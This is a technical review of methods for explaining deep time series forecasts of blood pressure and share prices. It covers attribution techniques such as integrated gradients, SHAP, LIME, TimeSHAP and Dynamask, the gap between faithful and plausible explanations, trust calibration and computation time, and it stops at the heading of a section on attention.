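# Explaining Deep Time Series Forecasts in Medicine and Finance: Methods, Limits and Effects on Trust

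## What is being explained, and what it means to trust a forecast well

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a patient's blood pressure every fifteen seconds or a share's closing price every trading day. A deep forecaster is a neural network that takes past values of one or more such series and predicts later values, or the risk of a later event. The network computes its forecast using a great many fitted numbers, hardly any of which has a meaning that a doctor or an investor could look up. Explanation methods try to make the forecast understandable, usually by showing which past measurements led to it. Whether an explanation correctly describes what the network computed and whether it helps people use the forecast better are separate questions, because an explanation can do either without the other.

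### A blood pressure and a share price

Blood pressure often falls under general anaesthesia. Kapral, Dibiasi and colleagues (2024), in *Development and external validation of temporal fusion transformer models*, trained a network on operations at the General Hospital of Vienna to forecast mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. The network is a temporal fusion transformer, which is designed to forecast several time points at once. It takes the last eight minutes of 52 inputs, including heart rate, oxygen saturation, drug doses and age, and returns the next seven minutes of pressure as 28 values, one every fifteen seconds. The forecasts missed by an average of 4 mmHg on Viennese patients who were not in the training data, and by 7 mmHg on patients from a public Korean database.

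*MASTER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a network that takes eight trading days of indicators for every share in a market and returns one number per share. This number is the relative change in the share's closing price over the following five days, standardised against all the other shares on that date. A positive number means that the share should do better than the average share, but its price may still fall in a bad week, so a forecast of whether the price will rise or fall needs the raw change.

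Direction is also very hard to forecast. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) tested nine models on hourly data for cryptocurrencies, currencies and share indices. On average, they got the direction right 50.08% of the time, about the same as chance. For daily returns on individual shares, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, report about 51% for their better models. An edge that small can still be worth something to a fund that spreads it over thousands of positions, but it is worth almost nothing to a person deciding about one share, however well the forecast is explained.

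### Forecasts of values and forecasts of risk

The Vienna network forecasts values, but most clinical systems forecast the risk of an event. *Pharmacokinetic State Space Models for Unbiased Prediction of Haemodynamic Collapse* (2026) mostly covers such systems in its short history of the field, beginning with the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product that condenses the shape of the pressure wave into a number from 0 to 100. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a deep learning example in *Transformer-based deep learning model for real-time prediction of intraoperative hypotension*. They used data from 319,699 operations at a hospital in Nanjing to develop and test networks that give the probability of hypotension (a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute) 5, 10 and 15 minutes ahead.

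A forecast of values can be converted into a forecast of risk. Kapral and colleagues' network predicts 28 values, each with an upper and a lower limit. They fitted a bell curve to the limits and used it to calculate the probability of a pressure below 65 mmHg. With a cut-off of 50%, predicted pressures of 68, 58, 57 and 59 mmHg at one, three, five and seven minutes become "no, yes, yes, yes". The pressures can't be recovered from those answers. Zhao (2026) points out in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* that a yes/no forecast cannot distinguish a brief, shallow dip from a long, deep one. Zhao's model, which uses boosted decision trees rather than a neural network, forecasts the total shortfall below 65 mmHg over the next 15 minutes. One minute at 63 mmHg gives a total of 2 mmHg·min and five minutes at 55 mmHg gives 50 mmHg·min, although both count as a "yes".

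Whether the network forecasts a risk or a value determines what has to be explained. The explanation should show why the pressure is expected to cross a threshold in the first case, and why it is expected to reach the predicted level in the second. The measurements that account for a crossing may differ from those that account for a further fall of ten points.

### Notation, and the size of a full explanation

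Write X for the forecaster's input: a look-back window of T times, at each of which there are measurements of D variables. The entry x(t, d) is the value of variable d at time t. The forecaster is a function f that returns W numbers,

ŷ(1), …, ŷ(W) = f(X),

one for each horizon, that is, for each distance ahead. In the survey by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a forecast with W = 1 goes by the name of single-step and one with more horizons by that of multi-step; it is univariate if D = 1 and multivariate if D is larger. For event forecasts, ŷ(w) is a probability.

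An attribution is a score a(t, d, w) for how much the measurement x(t, d) contributed to the forecast ŷ(w), so a full explanation has T × D × W scores. For the Vienna network, that is 32 × 52 × 28 = 46,592 scores, or somewhat fewer because inputs such as age do not change during an operation. The share forecaster has only one output per share, but it mixes information between shares, so one company's history can influence another's forecast. D must therefore include every indicator of every share. With 300 shares, 20 indicators per share and eight days of data, a single forecast would have 48,000 scores.

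An explanation with 46,592 scores is too long to read during an operation, so researchers add the scores up. Kapral and colleagues worked with attention weights, numbers inside the network that set how strongly one position draws on another. They summed the weights over all inputs to get one score per time step, and over all time steps to get one score per input. By these sums, past pressure was the most important input, and the moments when the patient received the anaesthetic propofol stood out among the time steps. But summing loses the pairing of input and time, so high scores for propofol and for the last minute do not establish that propofol in the last minute mattered. A single score for the whole forecast curve also cannot show whether a measurement drives the forecast one minute ahead but contributes nothing to the forecast seven minutes ahead.

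### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation read from attention weights is built-in, because the weights are part of the network. A post-hoc explanation is computed after a model has been trained, often with a method that works on any model. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, call the built-in kind "ante-hoc". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that built-in explanations are more accurate because they come from the model itself. They argue that a model's inherent interpretability is a claim that needs the same tests as any other.

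Explanations also differ in scope. A ranking of inputs across all the operations in a data set explains the whole model, while a chart of the measurements behind one patient's forecast at 10:42 explains only that forecast. A correct ranking can mislead about an individual patient. If past pressure dominates in nearly every operation, it will top the ranking, even if the forecast at 10:42 depended mainly on a drug.

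Most of the later evidence depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person. For example, a hypothetical forecaster uses only blood pressure, and continues the last minute's trend from the latest reading. The pressure was 74 mmHg a minute ago and is 72 now, so the forecast for four minutes ahead is 72 − 4 × 2 = 64 mmHg. The patient received propofol ninety seconds ago, and a chart beside the forecast gives that dose the highest score. An anaesthetist will find the chart convincing because propofol lowers blood pressure. But the chart is not faithful to the model, because the forecast would still be 64 if the dose were deleted from the record.

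The harm comes with the next patient, who has just received propofol and whose pressure is holding at 72. The forecaster predicts 72. An anaesthetist who believes the forecaster accounts for the drug will be reassured by a forecast that ignores it. A faithful chart, with all its weight on two pressure readings, would have looked crude, but it would have shown the anaesthetist that the drug played no part in the forecast.

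Something close to this happens in practice, at least in language models, which are indirect evidence about forecasting models. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined the medical concepts that language models cited as reasons for their answers in clinical decision support. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms had driven the answer. The share was highest for anatomical findings, at 31.8%.

Asking experts whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Even plausibility is hard to judge for time series because, as Rojat and colleagues note, few people can understand a plotted signal at a glance, as most can a photograph. Some researchers now score the two properties separately. *Temporal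 Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) measures faithfulness by altering the input and observing how the prediction changes, and plausibility by checking whether the highest-scoring measurements are those that a standard scale of organ failure counts as severe.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

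### Trust and reliance

Surveys often give trust as the reason for explaining forecasts. Kim and colleagues write that explaining forecasts of share prices or vital signs can help users understand and trust them. Rojat and colleagues hold that explanations naturally bring trust, but add that most methods for time series serve developers and neglect end users. Both papers review methods and do not report experiments on users. Increasing trust is also a strange goal, because the forecasts are sometimes wrong.

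The older literature on automation has a better definition of trust. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude: the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. A doctor may trust a forecast but have no time to act on it, or doubt it but follow it because the ward is busy. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by whether people follow the forecast, and the two measures can disagree.

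Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much follow its wrong forecasts, which is over-reliance, and people who trust it too little reject its correct ones, which is under-reliance. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. They add two requirements that suit forecasting well. Trust should have resolution, meaning that it differs greatly when ability does, and temporal specificity, meaning that it follows changes in ability from moment to moment. A forecasting model with a good yearly record may fail during sudden bleeding, when trust based on its average performance would be too high.

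Lee and See also give a reason to expect explanations to help. In their account, people base their trust on a system's performance, the process it uses, and its intended purpose. An explanation adds information about process to what a track record shows about performance. But they also say that people tend to trust a process they can understand and that *seems* capable of meeting their goals, and an unfaithful explanation can create that impression as easily as a faithful one.

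### One hundred forecasts

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a forecaster makes 100 forecasts, and 80 are right. A user first sees the forecasts without explanations (AI-only support) and then, in a second run of the same kind, with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right forecasts followed, of 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong forecasts followed, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) |
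| All forecasts followed, of 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 25 points | 0 points |
| Right followed plus wrong rejected | 70 | 74 |

With explanations, acceptance rises from 70% to 90%, which would count as a success in a study that measured only acceptance. But the user can no longer tell right forecasts from wrong ones. Without explanations, 60 of the 70 forecasts the user followed were right, or 86%. With explanations, 72 of 90 were right, or 80%, the same share anyone would expect from following forecasts at random.

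In the last row of the table, the number of good decisions rises from 70 to 74 because most forecasts are right, so a user who accepts more of them will be right more often. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If rejecting a right forecast does 1 unit of harm and following a wrong one does c units, the total is 20 + 10c without explanations and 8 + 18c with them, so explanations increase the total harm when c exceeds 1.5. Real studies need the same breakdown. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points without measurably helping people tell correct advice from incorrect.

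In both fields c can be large or small. Zhu and colleagues found that the odds of acute kidney injury after surgery rose by 10% for every 60 mmHg·min that a patient had spent below 65 mmHg, so ignoring a correct warning may be dangerous. Following a false one means giving unnecessary fluid or drugs, at the risk of fluid overload or extra work for the heart. False warnings are common. At five minutes, their network caught 89% of the cases in which hypotension followed but also raised an alarm in 28% of the others. If pressure fell in one case out of ten, 1,000 cases would bring 89 correct alarms and 249 false ones. Even a correct warning has uncertain value because, as Zhao stresses, predicting low pressure does not show that treating it helps. In finance, a wrong forecast costs money directly, and trading on a right one also has costs. Rahimikia and colleagues found that trading costs of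 40 basis points (0.4%) made the risk-adjusted return negative for every model in their cost comparison, and they warn of substantial losses where firms adopt such models without enough validation.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematical analysis can show what a scoring method must or cannot do for whole classes of models, whatever the data. In tests on artificial series, researchers plant a known cause, such as a spike at a certain time, and check whether the method gives it the highest scores. On real series nobody knows the right explanation, so researchers alter the measurements with the highest scores and see how far the forecast moves. This tests faithfulness but may give the model inputs unlike its training data, such as a pulse that drops to the average for one second.

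None of this involves a user. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations of explanation methods include people. Experiments with clinicians, investors and others can show whether explanations change trust, reliance and the quality of decisions if they compare forecasts with explanations to forecasts alone, and report results separately for right and wrong forecasts. Even then, a good result is little evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is not. Users would do better with these explanations even though all of them would be false.

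Studies of reliance also use inconsistent terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance" as names from different schemes for the same case, in which a person starts out wrong, takes correct advice and ends up right. Reviewers who pool such studies can estimate an average effect, but they must first decide which studies measured the same thing. Few of the experiments used deep time series forecasters, and results from images, tables or simpler models are indirect evidence. Interviews and workplace observation cannot measure an effect, but they can show whether anyone on a busy ward opens the explanation.

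## Scoring each past measurement after the model is trained

Nearly every post-hoc attribution method scores a measurement by estimating how the forecast would have changed if that measurement had been different. The methods differ in what they replace the measurement with and in what they assume about the remaining measurements. With a deep network, those choices can change which measurement gets the highest score.

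### A forecaster small enough to check by hand

Suppose a forecaster predicts blood pressure a few minutes ahead from three measurements, using the formula

forecast = 10 + 0.6 × pressure now + 0.3 × pressure five minutes ago − 0.1 × heart rate.

Across all patients, the three measurements average 80 mmHg, 80 mmHg and 75 beats per minute, so the average forecast is 10 + 48 + 24 − 7.5 = 74.5 mmHg. The forecast for the patient in the table is 61.0 mmHg.

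| Measurement | Average | This patient | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure now | 80 | 65 | −15 | 0.6 | −9.0 |
| Pressure five minutes ago | 80 | 75 | −5 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Heart rate | 75 | 105 | +30 | −0.1 | −3.0 |

The contributions add up to −13.5, the gap between 74.5 and 61.0. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same rule, weight times distance from the average, for any linear model with independent inputs.

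These scores are measured against a baseline, which is either a reference input or an average forecast. A patient whose current pressure was 80 would get a score of zero for that reading, even though the formula still multiplies the 80 by 0.6. The zero means that the reading is ordinary, so a doctor would be wrong to conclude that the model ignored it.

A deep network has no fixed weight for heart rate. The effect of a fast heart rate on the forecast may depend on blood pressure, the trend over the last ten minutes or a drug, so there are several reasonable ways to measure that effect.

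### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient, ∂f/∂x(t, d), is a network's closest equivalent to a weight in a linear model. It is the rate at which the forecast changes when one measurement changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Software computes it with the same backward calculation used to train the network, one pass per output. A saliency map charts the sizes of these gradients over the whole window.

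The linear forecaster's gradients are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 for every patient, so they cannot show that this patient's heart rate is 30 beats above average. Multiplying each gradient by its measurement gives 39, 22.5 and −10.5. These add up to 51, the gap between the forecast and the 10 mmHg that the formula returns when every input is zero, so the scores compare this patient with someone who has no pulse.

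A gradient is accurate for small changes in an input but may be wrong for large ones. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Risk forecasts also flatten near the top because a probability cannot exceed 1, so gradients can fade when the predicted risk is highest.

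Their remedy is integrated gradients. With x′ as the baseline input, the score for one measurement is

IG(t, d) = (x(t, d) − x′(t, d)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(t, d) dα.

The calculation averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the patient's actual window, then multiplies each measurement's average gradient by the difference between its actual and baseline values. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it should be. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum of 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral, which they found enough to come within 5%. They advise checking the total against f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if it is off.

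Completeness matters most when someone has to account for every part of a number. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) describes it as crucial in financial auditing, where each basis point of change in predicted risk needs a justification.

Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight-line method always gives equal scores to two measurements with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs fix the family of methods in advance, so they single out integrated gradients among its close relatives but provide little evidence about whether that family was the right one.

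### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, requires only the ability to run the model, while gradients require access to the inside of the network. LIME divides the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text, and makes thousands of copies with random parts switched off. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear formula to the results. It gives closer copies more weight using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits the number of parts in the formula to keep it short enough to read.

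LIME does not guarantee that its scores add up to the forecast minus the baseline, but users can estimate its error by checking how well the linear formula reproduces the model's outputs on the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. It is also unclear what "close" means in a time series. García-García and colleagues ask whether it should cover neighbouring moments or moments with a similar history, and they warn that LIME's explanation can change drastically from one time step to the next while the model stays stable. TS-MULE, a variant for time series, switches off whole segments rather than single points.

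Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are measurements, and the winnings are the forecast minus the baseline. Let F be the set of all measurements and v(S) the forecast when only the measurements in the set S are known. The score for measurement i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is only a way of averaging. It amounts to revealing the measurements one at a time in a random order, noting how far the forecast moves when i appears, and taking the mean over all possible orders.

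SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version, defines v(S) as the forecast to expect given the measurements in S. They prove that only one set of additive scores has all of the following properties:

- The scores add up to the forecast minus the average forecast (local accuracy).
- A measurement that is missing from the input scores zero (missingness).
- If the model changes so that a measurement contributes more than before, or the same, whatever else is known, its score does not fall (consistency).

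The proof takes v as given. As the later examples show, a good deal depends on how one fills in the measurements outside S.

In practice, there can be too many sets to evaluate them all. The Vienna blood-pressure network takes up to 1,664 measurements, and the number of subsets of 1,664 measurements has 501 digits. KernelSHAP therefore uses a sample of subsets. It fits a regression on switched-off copies, as LIME does, but with different weights. A copy in which s of the M parts remain on gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts out of M. Lundberg and Lee prove that a regression with these weights returns the Shapley values when it includes every subset. Because KernelSHAP uses only a sample, it returns an estimate of those values.

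### Why the methods disagree about a deep network

On the linear forecaster, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values all return −9.0, −1.5 and −3.0, provided that the baseline is the average patient and LIME can use all three measurements. Their scores differ once measurements interact. Suppose the forecaster subtracts a further 6 mmHg when pressure is below 70 and heart rate is above 100, a combination that can mean bleeding. Suppose also that this extra term increases steeply but smoothly, as it would in a network. The forecast is still 74.5 for the average patient but drops to 55.0 for this patient, so the difference to explain is −19.5.

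| Method | Pressure now | Pressure five minutes ago | Heart rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (change per unit) | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | – |
| Integrated gradients | −9.0 | −1.5 | −9.0 | −19.5 |
| Shapley values | −12.0 | −1.5 | −6.0 | −19.5 |
| LIME, small σ | −15.0 | −1.5 | −9.0 | −25.5 |

The plain gradients miss the extra term because it is already fully on at this patient's readings. Integrated gradients gives all 6 mmHg to heart rate. On the straight line from the average patient to this one, pressure passes 70 before heart rate passes 100, so heart rate triggers the extra term. Shapley values split the 6 mmHg evenly, since each of the two measurements is added last in half of the orders. LIME's scores depend on σ. When only the nearest copies count, switching off either measurement removes the full 6 mmHg, so LIME gives 6 mmHg to each and the total is too high. When all copies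 count equally, LIME's scores match the Shapley values in this example.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar split over a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, and write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. That seems right, and it means that a list of good properties doesn't settle which result to use. Two charts can both be correct accounts of the same forecast even if one gives heart rate a score of −9.0 and the other gives it −6.0.

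The methods may also suit different purposes. García-García and colleagues cite a comparison on financial series in which integrated gradients was better at showing when something important had happened. Permutation, which shuffles a variable's values and measures how much worse the forecasts get, was better at showing which variable mattered.

### Choosing a baseline and removing a measurement

An anaesthetist may want to compare a patient with that patient's own earlier state rather than with the average patient. Suppose that half an hour ago this patient had two pressure readings of 70 and a heart rate of 70, for which the original linear formula forecasts 66. Measured against that earlier state, the contributions to the current forecast of 61.0 are −3.0, +1.5 and −3.5. Heart rate's contribution is now the largest in size, and the older pressure reading's contribution has changed sign.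 The model and the patient are the same as before, but the contributions now explain why the forecast is lower than it was half an hour ago instead of why it is lower than usual.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a method removes a single measurement. Few forecasters accept a missing value, so the method has to substitute another number. The next table shows five ways to remove the current reading of 65 from the linear forecaster's input. The last row uses a conditional model, a second model that predicts a missing measurement from the rest of the patient's record, and assumes that it predicts a pressure of 73.

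| Replacement | Value | New forecast | Score for the reading | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 22.0 | +39.0 | This reading with no blood pressure at all |
| Average | 80 | 70.0 | −9.0 | This reading with an average one |
| Draws from other patients | 80 on average | 70.0 on average | −9.0 | This reading with those of patients in general |
| Previous reading | 75 | 67.0 | −6.0 | The last five minutes with no change |
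| Draws from a conditional model | 73 on average | 65.8 on average | −4.8 | This reading with what the record led one to expect |

Zero is a poor choice for raw blood pressure but can be sensible elsewhere. Many networks receive standardised inputs, for which zero is the average. For a share's daily return, zero means the price did not move, which is ordinary.

Averages and random draws give the same answer here only because the formula is linear. If the formula included the extra term for bleeding, draws below 70 would activate it. If a fifth of patients had pressures that low, the forecast after removal would then average 68.8 instead of 70.

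Both kinds of replacement can also create inputs unlike anything in the data (off-distribution inputs), and the network's response to them may be meaningless. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that this problem particularly affects Shapley values, because computing them requires mixing the input with the baseline.

A conditional model keeps the altered input realistic, but it can give a nonzero Shapley value to a reading that the forecast doesn't use. If the formula is changed to 10 + 0.9 × pressure now − 0.1 × heart rate, the pressure reading from five minutes ago has no effect on the forecast. Its Shapley value is zero when draws from other patients fill the gaps. Suppose conditional expectations fill them instead, and each 1 mmHg departure from average in one pressure reading predicts a departure of 0.8 mmHg in the other. The older reading is 5 mmHg below average. When it is known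 and the current one is not, it lowers the expected current pressure by 4 mmHg and the forecast by 3.6. It comes before the current reading in half of the orders and adds nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is −1.8.

Zero correctly shows that the model doesn't use the older reading, but computing it requires feeding the model pairs of readings that no patient would produce. The −1.8 describes what one can infer about the forecast from the older reading, which a clinician could easily mistake for what the model uses. This problem comes from autocorrelation, the dependence of a series on its own past, and *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that standard attribution methods cannot avoid it.

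### Methods built for series

Researchers have developed several methods for sequences, each to fix a particular failure of the general methods. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) addresses a problem with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a running summary called the hidden state. KernelSHAP, applied to the latest step, leaves that summary unchanged, so the latest measurements get all the credit for the prediction. TimeSHAP instead alters the whole sequence, replacing removed values with averages from the training data. It scores whole variables, whole events (all the measurements at one step) or single cells (one variable at one step).

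They tried it on a network that detects when fraudsters take over bank accounts. On average, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the score. In one sequence, the transaction under review contributed almost nothing (0.001), while an event four steps earlier contributed 0.48. That earlier event was a change of account settings. A login and a transaction followed it, a pattern that fraud analysts recognise as a typical takeover.

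Half of the bank sequences had more than 138 events, far too many for exact Shapley values. TimeSHAP therefore works backwards from the latest event until everything older has a joint score below a chosen tolerance, then groups those older events together. Exact calculation was possible for 10% of the sequences before this pruning and for 58.3% after it. For the rest, TimeSHAP still estimates the scores by sampling. When Bento and colleagues repeated the calculation ten times, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.71 times their mean without pruning and 0.98 times with it, which is still a lot of noise for a chart that somebody might act on.

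Older measurements often matter little. In *CNN-transformer-based model explained by SHAP and multi-head attention weights*, the ten most recent values accounted for about 85% of the total magnitude of the SHAP scores. Pruning older measurements is riskier when the forecast depends on a much earlier event, such as a dose of a slow-acting drug.

TimeSHAP explains the final prediction of a sequence. A patient in intensive care gets a new prediction at every time step, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts the method to explain each prediction from the measurements available by then.

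WindowSHAP reduces the number of scores by dividing the series into stretches of time and giving each stretch a single score. According to García-García and colleagues, a dynamic version uses long windows where little matters and short ones around critical events. They also describe Vector SHAP, which groups all the past values of one variable, on the ground that an economist would rather know the contribution of interest rates overall than that of the interest rate five months ago. Grouping greatly reduces the computation and makes the chart easier to read, but it cannot show which reading within a group was responsible.

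FIT, short for feature importance in time, concentrates on what is new. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, start from the observation that a risk forecast shifts whenever fresh measurements arrive, and they ask how much of the shift each measurement explains by itself. They measure the distance between two forecasts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate:

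score = KL(new forecast ‖ old forecast) − KL(new forecast ‖ forecast with only this measurement added).

A conditional model fills in the other new measurements. Suppose the predicted risk of hypotension rises from 10% to 40% when a new set of readings arrives. With only the new pressure reading known, the risk would be 35%, and with only the new heart rate, it would be 12%. The KL divergence for the full shift is 0.31. Rounded to two decimals, pressure also scores 0.31, while heart rate scores 0.06. The formula requires a predicted distribution, so it suits risk forecasts. A network that predicts a single pressure value would first have to output a distribution around it.

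FIT scores a measurement only by its effect on the forecast made at the same step, so it misses effects that take time to appear. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) introduced WinIT to capture these delayed effects. WinIT removes a variable from time a up to the time of the forecast, then removes it from time a + 1 instead, and takes the difference between the two effects. It removes the later readings too because they carry much the same information as the reading at time a. If the first removal changes the predicted risk by 0.30 and the second by 0.05, the reading at time a scores 0.25. WinIT repeats this for the forecasts at several later steps and averages the results. On artificial data in which a spike changed the answer two steps later, FIT scored 0.002 for finding the spike and WinIT scored 0.996, on a scale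 where 1 is perfect. However, Leung and colleagues designed that test to expose this weakness in FIT, and the networks they tested were classifiers.

Dynamask gives up on contributions and looks for a short list. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, object that treating every reading as a separate input discards its context, and that a chart marking 90% of the inputs as important helps nobody. Their method fits a mask, a number m between 0 and 1 for each measurement, and replaces the measurement x with

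m × x + (1 − m) × μ,

where μ is the average of neighbouring readings of the same variable. A reading of 65 among neighbours averaging 73 would become 69 at m = 0.5. For forecasting they suggest an average over past readings only. The fitting procedure adjusts the mask to keep the forecast as close as possible to the original, in squared error for forecasts of values, while pushing a chosen share of the mask to 1 and the rest to 0. An additional penalty can discourage abrupt changes in the mask over time.

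The result shows which measurements suffice to reproduce the forecast. It does not show whether any of them raised or lowered it, and the mask values cannot be read as contributions because their sum has no meaning. Replacing measurements with a local average can also hide important ones. If pressure has been low and steady for the whole window, blurring it changes nothing, so Dynamask can mark it as unimportant even though it is the reason for a low forecast. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) nevertheless describes masks as the dominant approach to explaining time series models.

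### Separate scores for each horizon

Most of these methods were developed for classifiers, which return one answer. A forecasting model may return dozens, and the same measurement can contribute differently to each. Suppose a second formula forecasts pressure further ahead as 34 + 0.3 × pressure now + 0.3 × pressure five minutes ago − 0.1 × heart rate. The average forecast is again 74.5 and the patient's is 65.5. The current pressure contributes −4.5, half as much as in the first formula, while heart rate still contributes −3.0.

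Any attribution method can produce such scores by explaining one horizon at a time. Methods that alter the input need almost no extra computation for the additional horizons, because every run of the forecaster returns the whole curve. Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each horizon, which means 28 times as many passes for the Vienna network.

Two methods from 2026 address forecasting directly. One is SHAPformer, which Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) present in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. This forecaster is trained to handle hidden inputs, so computing its SHAP scores does not require invented replacement values. The method does not help explain a network already trained in the ordinary way.

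*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) works with MOMENT, a time series foundation model, which is a large network trained on many kinds of series so that it can forecast new ones with little or no further training. The method slides the look-back window forward one step at a time and records the network's embedding of each window, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. A large jump between successive embeddings suggests that the latest measurement gave the network new information. The score for each lag (each distance into the past) is the sum of the jumps since then, with older jumps counting for less. The method then converts the scores for each forecast horizon into shares that sum to 1.

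The output is a grid of lags by horizons, but the formula never uses the forecast for an individual horizon. The jumps are the same for all horizons, and the columns differ only because the researchers let the discount for age weaken as the horizon grows. The grid would therefore show distant horizons drawing on older data even if the network did the reverse. An optional second stage examines each horizon's forecast. It resamples blocks of the series and varies the strength of its cycles, so that the altered inputs keep a realistic rhythm, and then fits a small linear formula per horizon, much as LIME does. In the authors' own tests, this second stage mostly did worse than the first.

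A hospital or fund that uses a foundation model through a company's online service may not have access to its gradients or embeddings. It can still use methods that only need to run the model, such as KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and the simplest form of NVExplain's second stage, but every run adds a charge or a delay.

### The time it takes

Hertel and colleagues timed several methods on networks that forecast a week of hourly electricity load or prices. Li and colleagues did the same for MOMENT forecasts of 72 steps on four data sets. The two studies explained different networks, so it is safest to compare methods within each study.

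| Method | Forecaster explained | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| PermutationSHAP (averages over ten random orders) | Transformer, 168 horizons | 484–789 |
| KernelSHAP | Transformer, 168 horizons | 137–190 |
| WindowSHAP | Transformer, 168 horizons | 3.5–5.9 |
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer, 168 horizons | 0.6–0.7 |
| Integrated gradients | MOMENT, 72 horizons | 52–259 |
| TimeSHAP | MOMENT, 72 horizons | 20–159 |
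| NVExplain, first stage | MOMENT, 72 horizons | 2–15 |

The transformer needed about 5 milliseconds for the load forecast itself, so the KernelSHAP explanation took nearly 30,000 times as long. Grouping accounts for most of the time saved further down the table. WindowSHAP had only 13 groups to score for load and prices. SHAPformer runs through every combination of groups, and each additional group doubles the number of combinations. On an artificial data set with 14 groups and a larger network, SHAPformer took 21.9 seconds, well above the "less than one second" in the paper's abstract and slower than WindowSHAP. Integrated gradients, usually a fast method, was the slowest on MOMENT, probably because it needed separate backward passes for each of the 72 horizons.

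For a fund that forecasts returns over the next five days, any of these times is fast enough. In an operating theatre, the Vienna network receives new readings every fifteen seconds, so an explanation that took 137 seconds would be nine readings out of date when it appeared. Industrial monitoring can require even faster explanations. *ShaTS* (2025), which applies Shapley values to detecting faults and attacks in industrial equipment, sets a limit of one second. Ordinary SHAP exceeded this limit as the look-back window grew, while scoring each of 44 sensors and actuators as a single group took about the same time for every window length.

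FIT and WinIT do part of their computation in advance, since their conditional model needs training only once. After that, Leung and colleagues found three random draws per removal sufficient, though the running time grows in proportion to the number of later steps that WinIT covers. Dynamask has to fit a new mask for every forecast. Explaining fewer forecasts also saves time. Bento and colleagues ran TimeSHAP only on sequences that the network had flagged as fraud. A hospital could likewise explain only alarms, but staff would then get no explanation when the forecaster misses a problem.

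## Attention and forecasters built to explain themselves

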